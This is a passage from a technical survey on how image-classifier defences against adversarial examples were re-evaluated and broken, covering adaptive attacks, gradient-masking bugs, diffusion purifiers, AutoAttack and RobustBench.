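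**Reusing an attack built for another defence.** Roth and colleagues did this with averaging. Tramèr and colleagues found the habit common and suspect that earlier papers on broken defences are partly to blame, since these usually present the attack that finally worked and leave out the failed attempts, so readers don't learn how to develop an attack themselves. Their own paper therefore describes the initial hypotheses for each defence, including the wrong ones.

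Combining a new defence with adversarial training can make a network less robust than adversarial training alone if the defence weakens the attack used in training. This happened with thermometer encoding. The adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network ended at 0.16% accuracy under attack, although ordinary adversarial training had held at 43.6% in the designers' own tests. Adding ME-Net to adversarial training also reduced robustness.

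Some of the original attacks failed for mundane reasons. Breaking ensemble diversity required no adaptation, only a more thorough use of standard attacks. The original evaluation ran ten steps, each one tenth of the perturbation budget, so a colour value that started at the original and took one wrong step could no longer reach the edge of the allowed range. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A newer attack that follows the decision boundary cut it to 0%. For temporal dependency, the original attack was essentially the right one, but its code compared the half-recording with the wrong part of the target sentence. The attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, which pointed to the error. After the repair it always succeeded, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of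 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

The accuracy reported for the error-correcting codes defence was clearly too high, even without a new attack. The paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is just enough to turn every image the same grey. With ten classes of equal size, true robust accuracy at that budget cannot exceed 10%.

### How far the thirteen results generalise

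Thirteen out of thirteen can't be read as a failure rate because of how Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences. They required that a defence had passed peer review at one of the three conferences and that it clearly illustrated some concept. If they expected two defences to fail in identical situations, they took only one. Carlini says more casually that they studied defences that "looked interesting". A defence looks interesting to an attacker partly because he can see how to break it, which pushes the count up. Dropping near-duplicates may push it down. Nobody knows the net effect. The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues took every defence at one conference that met a stated condition, so its seven out of nine is a failure rate for that conference.

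Still, choosing which defences to attack is a milder problem than choosing which results to report. Tramèr and colleagues say that they reported every defence they initially chose, so none was dropped for withstanding attack. They even kept some that turned out to fail in similar ways, against their own rule. With every result reported, chance is not a plausible explanation, because if half of all published defences were sound, a random draw of thirteen would contain no sound ones only about once in 8,000 draws. The result is consistent with many published defences being sound only if the attackers could pick out the weak ones just by reading the papers. That is possible, since they were among the most experienced people in the world at this, but then reviewers could have been told what to look for.

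The individual results are better supported. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publication and offered them the code or the adversarial examples. Twelve of the thirteen groups replied, and all twelve confirmed the new evaluations.

It is less clear whether the underlying ideas have merit. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the evidence offered for them was inadequate. By their account, most of the thirteen added nothing measurable. Mixup inference ended at 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same adversarially trained network without it, and a gap of 1.4 points could easily disappear under a better attack. ME-Net's 15% seems more reliable. The attack did no better when they removed the preprocessing, which suggests that training on damaged pictures had made the network itself slightly robust.

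Later citations often omit these distinctions. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the study as showing that similar adaptive strategies could break all thirteen defences, whereas Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single strategy would have been enough. The 2026 paper also reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, though it lowers clean accuracy and scales poorly to large models.

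An anonymous conference reviewer of Tramèr and colleagues' paper raised a related limit. The study mostly examined defences that do not rest on adversarial training, so we can learn little from it about the family with the best record. Another reviewer asked how many of the thirteen had really needed an attack made by hand, given that several fell to a better-tuned PGD. The question is fair, and ensemble diversity is a clear example of such a defence. Tramèr and colleagues replied that AutoAttack had only partly succeeded on two of the four defences that both groups tested. A third reviewer, who works in security, found "white-box" too vague and wanted the paper to specify exactly what each attacker could query or compute.

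### What "adaptive" adds to a claim

For The Odds are Odd, one can put a rough size on what the designers' effort achieved. Under an attack that ignored the detector, accuracy was 92.7%. Their adaptive attack lowered it to 56.0%, and feature matching with averaging lowered it to 0%. The adaptive attack removed about 37 points of error and left 56. A reader who had trusted only the adaptive figure would have been closer to the truth and still badly wrong. (The later attackers may not have used exactly the same network, so the split is approximate.)

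An attack can therefore be adaptive and still be poorly designed. As with any other attack, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the defence's robust accuracy, and the gap between the two is unknown. Tramèr and colleagues add an informal rule that for any attack, one can build a fragile defence that stops it. This applies to adaptive attacks too, once a later paper reuses them. They recommend treating attacks from earlier papers as a sanity check and putting those results in an appendix.

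Carlini does not think the designers were careless or dishonest. Good attacks take time, and someone who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, since conferences seldom publish negative results. Each of the three conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defence papers a year, more than the few reviewers with experience of attacks could check. He was most worried that many of the papers had argued at length that their defences did not depend on gradient masking, even though they did.

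Readers can partly judge the effort behind an adaptive attack by checking whether its loss is highest on images that defeat the system, whether the attack included every random or non-differentiable part of the defence, and whether accuracy was still falling when the designers stopped. Zimmermann and colleagues use planted examples to quantify this judgement for defences their test can handle. The ensemble diversity evaluation would have failed the last check, because tripling the step size alone would have shown that accuracy was still falling.

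## Disputed and repeated re-evaluations since 2023

Every group that answered Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 accepted the new results. Re-evaluations since 2023 have gone less smoothly. The designers of one defence answered each attack with a new version of their code, and a team of attackers mistakenly exceeded the perturbation budget. Several teams also published very different accuracies for the same purifier because they computed its gradients differently.

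### AI-Guardian's three secrets

AI-Guardian appeared in 2023 at IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, with a claimed accuracy under attack of 98%. The defence depends on three secrets: a mask *M* that marks some pixels for overwriting, a pattern *Z* that supplies their new values, and a permutation *P* that shuffles the class labels. With *M* equal to 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where the pattern replaces it, the overwritten image is

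$$t(x) = M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z$$

The designers train one network *f* to give an ordinary image its true label *y* and an overwritten image the shuffled label *P*(*y*). The defended system overwrites each incoming image, classifies it and undoes the shuffling:

$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big)$$

An attacker may have the weights of *f* and may query the defended system for its logits. The designers argued that the secrets were safe because an attacker would have to hack the server to get them.

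Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three on MNIST through ordinary queries, with attack code that GPT-4 wrote under his direction:

1. For the mask, he queried an all-black image and then 784 images with a single lit pixel each. If lighting a pixel left the logits unchanged, the defence was overwriting that pixel.
2. The permutation took no queries. Since *f* has learned to answer *P*(*y*) for an altered image of class *y*, pushing such images towards *P*(*y*) is easier than pushing them towards any other wrong label. Ten steps of PGD for each pair of classes showed which target was easiest.
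3. For the pattern, he built a copy of the defence with a guessed *Z* and adjusted the guess until the copy's logits matched the real ones. Each answer contains ten logits and there are at most 784 unknown values, so about 80 images are enough, and the first step had already queried more than that.

Every step worked perfectly on 100 models with different secrets. An attacker who has the secrets can attack the system end to end. At a budget of 0.25, Carlini's attack on the designers' own models produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time. He compares the remaining 8% with the claimed 98%. Accuracy was 0% if any wrong label counts as a success. The designers acknowledged that the attack fools their defence.

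Kerckhoffs' principle rules out relying on secrets that an attacker can extract through queries, and AI-Guardian's designers had not tested whether its secrets could be extracted this way. They had also never defined the set of possible patterns, so it was unclear how to draw a new one. Their own results were also a warning sign, because they reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at an ℓ∞ distance of 2.0, twice the full range of a pixel value.

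### SABRE in four versions

A year later the same conference accepted SABRE, a preprocessor placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence. They also reported 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under twenty steps of PGD.

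Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the high figures to one line of the evaluation code. The line wrapped the preprocessor in BPDA, a technique meant to overcome gradient masking. The preprocessor already had a useful derivative, and the wrapper caused gradient masking by replacing that derivative with the identity function's. Without the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5%, and to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of seven. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

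The designers accepted this result and released a revised defence. Carlini broke that one on CIFAR-10 as well, and two more versions followed.

| Version | What the designers changed | What Carlini changed in the attack | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | – | Removed the substitute gradient | 0% |
| Second | Rounded the colour values before the other steps | Added a substitute gradient for the rounding | 0%, on a network he trained himself |
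| Third, late May 2024 | Rounded to eight levels inside the denoising network | Left out the rounding while computing the attack | 0%, down from 90% |
| Fourth, 4 June 2024 | Removed all rounding | Stepped in the opposite direction | 4% |

The rounding in the second version was supposed to be differentiable. For a scaled colour value *s*, the code computes

$$\lfloor s\rfloor - e\,s + \text{step}(s)$$

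where *e* is a constant and the step adds 1 once the fractional part is large enough. The output rises in jumps as *s* rises, but between the jumps its slope is −*e*. PGD sees only the slope, so it moves each value in the wrong direction. In the third version the rounding had no smooth substitute, the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD made no progress. The fourth version contained no rounding, yet PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient makes the classifier more accurate, going against it might make it less so, and he reversed the sign of the step size. He does not explain why the gradients pointed backwards.

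The second version was more robust on MNIST, where it rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 and Carlini's attack succeeded only 21% of the time. Such rounding protects MNIST digits because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a change of 0.3 cannot move such a pixel past the halfway point. But a 2017 paper had reported only 13% attack success against rounding alone, so the rest of SABRE seemed to reduce robustness. When Carlini rounded pixels to eleven levels instead of two, his attack succeeded every time.

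The published reply by SABRE's designers addresses Carlini's criticism of their evaluation, but not the attacks on the later versions. They agreed that accuracy at a budget of 0.5 should in theory be no better than guessing, but said this did not guarantee "that any attack method would find such perturbations". That is true, but it means their 92.66% measured performance against the attacks they had run, not the classifier's robustness. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several fixed attacks for each image, and had left attacks designed for SABRE to future work. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini replied that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them.

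It remains unclear which program produced the numbers in the SABRE paper. According to Carlini, the designers first said they had accidentally left rounding, a necessary part of the defence, out of the release. They later said that the fourth version, which has no rounding, matched the original experiments. He argues that it cannot, because the paper reports 93% under PGD and this version gives 100%. He sent the designers adversarial examples for this version, and says they were unwilling to check them.

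An attack bounds the robust accuracy of only the version of a defence it was run on. If designers can answer every successful attack with a new version, nobody can refute their claim of robustness, because it no longer refers to a fixed system. Designers who object that an attacker tested the wrong system are sometimes right, as Dhillon and Carlini's correction on stochastic activation pruning showed. Readers can tell a valid objection from a changed defence if the designers release code and weights at publication that reproduce the published figures. A later version may well be better, but it needs its own evaluation.

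### Ensemble Everything Everywhere, and a bug in the attack

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a more promising defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). The classifier receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise. Small additional classifiers read its inner layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their logits:

1. Subtract each layer's largest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
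2. Subtract from each class's scores the highest score that any layer gave it.
3. For each class, output the third-highest remaining score.

This keeps a single badly fooled layer from deciding the result. The designers reported robust accuracies, without adversarial training, of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. They also showed that an attack that started from a plain grey picture and targeted a given class produced recognisable features of that class. Truly robust networks often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were usable.

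In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first ran a test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, which measures how many planted adversarial examples an attack finds. The original attack found 60%, below the 95% needed to pass. Zhang and colleagues then trained the defence with the public code and strengthened the attack in stages, using 100 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

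| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the random noise (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

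The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average over all layers. CrossMax bases each class's final score on at most two layers, and which layers these are can change abruptly, so its gradient is a poor guide. The attackers computed perturbations on the modified model, which kept the target's weights and preprocessing, and then transferred them to the full defence. These perturbations worked better than ones computed directly on the full defence.

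These are the corrected results. The first version of the paper, written by four of the seven authors, had reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes failing to reproduce this result and finding the mistake in the attackers' code. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. A colour value of 120 could rise to 128 in the first round, then 136, then 144. Fort measured total changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255. The corrected paper describes the faulty perturbations as ten times too large. Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, apologised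 publicly two days later.

Evaluation errors usually make a defence look too robust, but this one made it look too weak. The attack had exceeded the perturbation budget, so the figure near zero was not an upper bound on robust accuracy. The error was also easy to catch. It is hard to confirm that an attack failed because no adversarial example exists within the budget, but anyone can confirm a success by subtracting the original image from the altered one, checking the largest difference and running the classifier. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original data and defence. They thank Fort for finding the bug.

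Fort agrees that the defence is weaker than it first seemed but maintains that it is somewhat robust. With a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, he measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under attacks that kept to the budget, a figure he called preliminary. The networks and attacks were different from those that gave 13.6%, so the two results don't contradict each other, and both are far below 48%.

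He also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of labels. Most of the audience agreed with the network, seeing a road where the original was a house and a mountain where the original was the sea. If a change alters what people see, the true label has arguably changed too, and the image is no longer an adversarial example. This can happen in 32-by-32-pixel images with perturbations within 8/255. But two selected images and a short list of answers cannot account for a drop of more than 30 points. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their own adversarial examples were interpretable and others were not.

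### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such a model as a purifier. Like the older PixelDefend, it aims to replace an altered image with a clean-looking one nearby. It first mixes the incoming image *x* with random noise η:

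$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

The constant α, between 0 and 1, is chosen so that the added noise masks a small perturbation but leaves the subject recognisable. The diffusion model then removes the noise, in 100 steps on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The perturbation is still in the noisy image, scaled by √α, so the defence relies on the diffusion model removing it along with the noise.

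Attacking the whole system requires the gradient through all 100 steps, each of which runs a network with tens of layers. Software normally stores every intermediate result until the backward pass, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, found that an earlier implementation could not run even 30 steps on their graphics card. The original DiffPure evaluation instead used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. Under that attack, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

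Checkpointing gives the exact gradient by trading memory for time:

1. Run the purifier forwards and store only the image after each step.
2. Start from the last step. Recompute it from its stored image, this time keeping the intermediate results.
3. Pass the gradient back through that step and delete the intermediate results.
4. Repeat for the step before it, until the gradient reaches the original image.

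Only one step's intermediate results are in memory at a time, but the purifier has to run twice. Kang and colleagues combined this method with an extra loss that pushes the denoised images away from the noisy ones at several points in the process. Accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88%. In the same setting, accuracy was 83.37% under SPSA and 82.81% under Square Attack, so relying on these query attacks would have overstated robustness by about 36 points.

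BPDA with the identity function takes less compute, but it works less well against diffusion purifiers than against older preprocessors. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this is because a diffusion purifier, unlike blurring or JPEG compression, changes even clean images considerably.

Exact gradients are also easy to compute incorrectly. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in every earlier checkpointing implementation they examined. In one common setup, rounding made the step times differ slightly between the forward run and the recomputation. Over DiffPure's 100 steps, these differences accumulated until the gradient error was as large as the gradient itself. Other attacks averaged the gradient over only 10 to 20 random purifications, although the average did not stabilize until about 64.

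A third fault affects guided purifiers such as GDMP, which use a gradient at each step to move the image being purified back towards the input image. Standard software does not differentiate through that gradient unless the programmer asks for it. MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only for guidance, had a reported accuracy of 92.67% because its designers' attack received almost no useful signal.

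With the faults repaired, plain AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% in only ten steps. That is within about a point of DiffAttack's result, so DiffAttack's extra loss was probably unnecessary. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, also judged earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and re-tested it using full gradients averaged over many samples.

### One purification or ten

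DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so the same adversarial example may be misclassified on one run and not on the next. Most earlier evaluations purified the finished example only once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected that this understates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image again. They count an attack as successful if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label. Kassis and colleagues added a majority vote, in which the system purifies the image ten times and returns the most common label.

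The choice of scoring rule can change the reported accuracy substantially, even if the attack stays the same. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier on 20% of purifications. A single test counts it as robust 80% of the time. The any-of-ten rule, which requires a correct label on all ten purifications, counts it as robust only 11% of the time. Under a majority vote, the correct label wins at least 97% of the time.

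The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first two rows use a smaller classifier than the others.

| An attack succeeds if it fools | Gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One purification | Approximate (adjoint method for DiffPure, BPDA for GDMP) | 70.64% | 75.59% |
| One purification | Exact, repaired | 48.05% | 19.53% |
| Any of ten | Full gradient as implemented for DiffHammer | 36.91% | 31.05% |
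| Any of ten | Exact, repaired | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| The majority vote of ten | BPDA | 72.27% | 53.52% |
| The majority vote of ten | Exact, repaired | 39.45% | 16.80% |

Only comparisons between rows with the same rule show the effect of better gradients. For DiffPure, the gain is about 20 points under the any-of-ten rule and 33 under the majority vote. The fall from 48% to 17% mostly reflects the stricter rule. MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy ended at 2.73% when a misclassification in any of 128 purifications counted against it, and at 25.78% under a majority vote. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy under the majority vote was between 30% and 33% against attacks with plain exact gradients.

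DiffPure therefore retains some ℓ∞ robustness against the best of these attacks, though much less than its designers reported. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the robustness of diffusion purifiers to their randomness. When the attacker knew the random values in advance, the purifiers showed little ability to remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* draws a similar conclusion from maps of how purifiers respond to small changes. The purifiers seldom restored the original image and more often smoothed or redirected the perturbation.

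### A low-frequency attack under a different limit

The most striking results in *DiffBreak* come from a different kind of attack. Pixel-by-pixel perturbations are easily lost in the noise the defence adds, so Kassis and colleagues made changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels. Their attack passes the image through a chain of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights learned separately for each pixel. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting.

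The attack limits LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network represents two images, to 0.05. It has no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit, so individual pixels can change by far more than 8/255 within the LPIPS limit. The result counts against any broad claim that diffusion purifiers remove every change a person would not notice, but it does not refute claims about 8/255, for which the figures in the table above still apply. The broader claim is relevant because Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against one attack without a norm limit, which distorts the geometry of the image. The low-frequency attack also reduced an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure to 0.78% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the classifier was trained against a different kind of change.

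### TARO

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, propose a purifier that treats cleaning as an optimisation problem. At each of 20 steps it adds a little noise to the current image and denoises it, does the same with more noise, and combines the results:

$$u = u_{\text{coarse}} + \gamma\,(u_{\text{fine}} - u_{\text{coarse}})$$

The coarse version has lost most of the perturbation and some detail, while the fine version has kept more of both. With γ = 1.4, the target lies beyond the fine version, so it exaggerates the recovered detail. The image then moves a short way towards the target. A variant, TARO-2-AA, adds a network trained to recognise adversarial perturbations.

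Purifiers that use a gradient in each step are easy to test badly, because the attacker has to differentiate through that gradient. CLIPure, an earlier purifier, had a reported accuracy of 91.1% under AutoAttack, but Wesego and Rooshenas measured 0% when they kept the full chain of gradients.

They tested their own defence in several ways, all on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Images | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
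|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT and a one-step approximation of the gradient, 8/255 | 512 per trial | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| AutoAttack with EOT and the full gradient, 8/255 | 128 | 71.09% | 87.50% |
| Low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, computed on the defence | 64 per trial | – | 90.10% |
| Low-frequency attack computed on a version of DiffPure and transferred | 64 per trial | – | 94.7% |

The full-gradient test is the best evidence about the ℓ∞ claim. It lowered TARO-2 by 17 points, which is probably more than the difference between the samples can explain, so the headline figure of 88.27% is too high. Wesego and Rooshenas also tested whether the purifier's robustness came from an operation inside it that blocks gradients. Removing the operation lowered accuracy by less than two points, but this test used the one-step approximation, so it could not reveal errors caused by the approximation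 itself.

The direct low-frequency test, run on a small sample, supports a claim about that attack and its LPIPS limit. The transferred version is much weaker evidence. It left accuracy at 94.7%, slightly above the 92.61% that TARO-2-AA achieved on unaltered images in a larger sample, so the perturbations seem to have had no effect. Perturbations that defeat DiffPure do not carry over to TARO, but they would also fail against a fragile purifier that fails on different images.

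Among classifiers of the same design, the best adversarially trained network in Wesego and Rooshenas's comparison keeps 66.01% accuracy under attack. TARO-2's 71.09% is only about five points higher. The 87.50% for TARO-2-AA would be a very large advance, but it was measured on 128 images with the designers' own attack.

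## Standard attack suites and automated attackers

TARO's designers chose and configured the attacks that produced its figures, and another team would have chosen differently. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed a common test, AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier. Tramèr and colleagues argued that year that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but a good fixed test could at least catch careless mistakes. AutoAttack spread quickly, and by the end of 2023 the papers behind it had about 2,500 citations, according to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024).

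### Four attacks with nothing to tune

Several of the evaluations described so far went wrong because the evaluator chose a bad step size or a loss whose gradient rounded to zero. AutoAttack has no settings for the evaluator to choose, and its four attacks tend to fail in different circumstances.

The first part is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. This guards against the fault in the ensemble diversity evaluation, where ten short steps could not make up for a single step in the wrong direction.

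The second part runs APGD again with another loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*_y is the true class's logit, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator changes sign exactly when the predicted label changes, and the denominator removes the effect of the logits' scale. If a correctly classified image has logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100, which is roughly what defensive distillation did, leaves the loss at −0.5, but the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. The ratio needs at least three classes, so it would not have helped with the ballot readers. The standard suite uses a targeted variant that tries several wrong labels in turn.

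FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of raising a loss within a budget. At each step it treats the classifier as linear and estimates the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary with class *t* as

$$d_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_t)\|_1}$$

then moves towards the closest boundary. For the linear target used earlier, the score is 1 and the sizes of the weights add up to 10, so the boundary is 0.1 away and a single step reaches it. The scale of the logits cancels here too.

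The fourth part is Square Attack, which needs no gradients and can therefore succeed when a defence has misled the other three.

The suite runs its attacks in sequence and passes on only the images that have survived so far, so its result is automatically the image-by-image worst case that Carlini and colleagues had asked for in 2019. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and a shortened suite. The network labelled 46 of the images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of those, and APGD with the logit ratio broke one of the remaining 27, which left 26 images, or 52%. Ordinary PGD had left 58%.

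Croce and Hein first ran the suite on more than 50 published models and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one, often by more than ten points. The paper on *RobustBench* likewise describes AutoAttack as improving almost all the original evaluations. Some corrections were modest, such as the drop from a reported 58% to 53.42% for an adversarially trained network from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Others were far larger, including the one for Feature Scatter described earlier.

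### RobustBench and its entry rules

A fixed suite can be accurate only for models it suits, so RobustBench restricts which models may enter. Croce and colleagues accept a defence if it

1. has gradients that are in general not zero,
2. gives the same output every time it runs on the same image, and
3. contains no optimisation loop.

They argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules match the three forms of obfuscated gradients fairly closely. They exclude rounding preprocessors, random resizing, PixelDefend and the diffusion purifiers, so the leaderboard does not cover many of the defences in dispute since 2023.

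AutoAttack can flag that its robustness estimate for a model on the leaderboard may be too high. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations, particularly of flagged models, and will list a submitted result if it is lower than AutoAttack's. They want the leaderboard to show the best known estimate of each model's robustness, whichever attack produced it. They also hope this will discourage designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

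The best figures in RobustBench's published model list, whose newest entries date from 2024, are these:

| Test set | Budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Ordinary networks score 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best listed model scores 59.53% from 2019, 65.87% from 2020 and 71.07% from 2023, so progress has been steady but slow. RobustBench's best ImageNet figure may be out of date, since *VanillaBench* (July 2026) reports robust accuracies of up to 64% at the same budget. But VanillaBench's CIFAR-10 models also reach only 64%, almost ten points below RobustBench's best, so the two evidently don't cover the same models, and the higher ImageNet figure needs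 confirmation.

### Dummy classes

AutoAttack is non-adaptive. The entry rules are meant to make this harmless by excluding models with masked gradients. But AutoAttack can still overstate the robustness of a defence that satisfies all three rules if the defence changes what counts as a wrong answer.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence of this kind called DUCAT. A classifier for *K* classes normally has *K* outputs. DUCAT gives it 2*K*, pairing each real class *y* with a dummy class *y* + *K*. For example, DUCAT trains the network to label clean cat images "cat" and adversarially altered ones "dummy cat". When the network outputs "dummy cat", the system reports "cat".

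AutoAttack tries to make some other output exceed the true class:

$$z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i < 0$$

To fool the system, an attacker has to beat both members of the pair:

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose an attack lowers the logit for "cat" to 2, while "dummy cat" rises to 6 and "dog" to 3.5. The first expression is 2 − 6 = −4, so by that measure the attack has succeeded by a wide margin. The second is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, and the system still outputs "cat". Further steps in the same direction don't help, because training has made the dummy class the easiest one for an altered cat image to reach. The loss is inconsistent, like the one Yin and colleagues used against their own detectors, but here it is built into the standard test.

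DAWA adds two losses, one that pushes the image out of the true class and one that pushes it out of the dummy class. The weight on the first is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

and the second gets 1 − α, so the attack concentrates on whichever of the two is currently ahead. The constant *c* sets how sharply it switches. Yu and colleagues tested networks that combine DUCAT with three forms of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255.

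| Training combined with DUCAT | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT, CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 29.56% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |

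In the first row, AutoAttack used 4,900 steps, and DAWA beat its result after three. Yu and colleagues write that AutoAttack "certifies" the 58.61%, but that figure was at least 29 points too high. The dummy classes may even have reduced robustness, since RobustBench lists adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks at 51% to 56%, though their training recipes differ in other ways too.

AutoAttack's search methods were probably adequate here. An evaluator could have wrapped the network so that it returned one score per real class, the larger of each pair, and run AutoAttack on the wrapped version. This would have attacked the defence end to end with the right success condition. It might still have been weaker than DAWA, because taking the larger of two scores passes back the gradient of only one, and Yu and colleagues found that such hard switching worked less well than their smooth weighting.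 Both attacks require someone to read the defence first and notice the pairing.

### A front end that leads gradients astray

Boytsov and colleagues found a different failure by accident. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. Gradient attacks then almost stopped working, although nothing in the design suggests masked gradients. The denoiser barely changes the image, is fully differentiable, and has a skip connection, which carries the input past the intermediate layers and normally helps gradients flow.

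They also tried an ensemble of three such systems that picks one at random for each answer. The table gives accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with ResNet-18 as the classifier.

| Attack | One network | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 88% | 89% |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 75% | – |
| Square Attack | 1% | 74% |
| AutoAttack's version for random defences, plus Square Attack | – | 70% |
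| BPDA, ignoring the front end's gradient | 0% | 3% |

Against a single network, AutoAttack's variety helped. Its gradient attacks failed, including FAB, which its designers had presented as resistant to gradient masking, but Square Attack succeeded on nearly every image. Against the ensemble, randomness prevented Square Attack from providing that safeguard.

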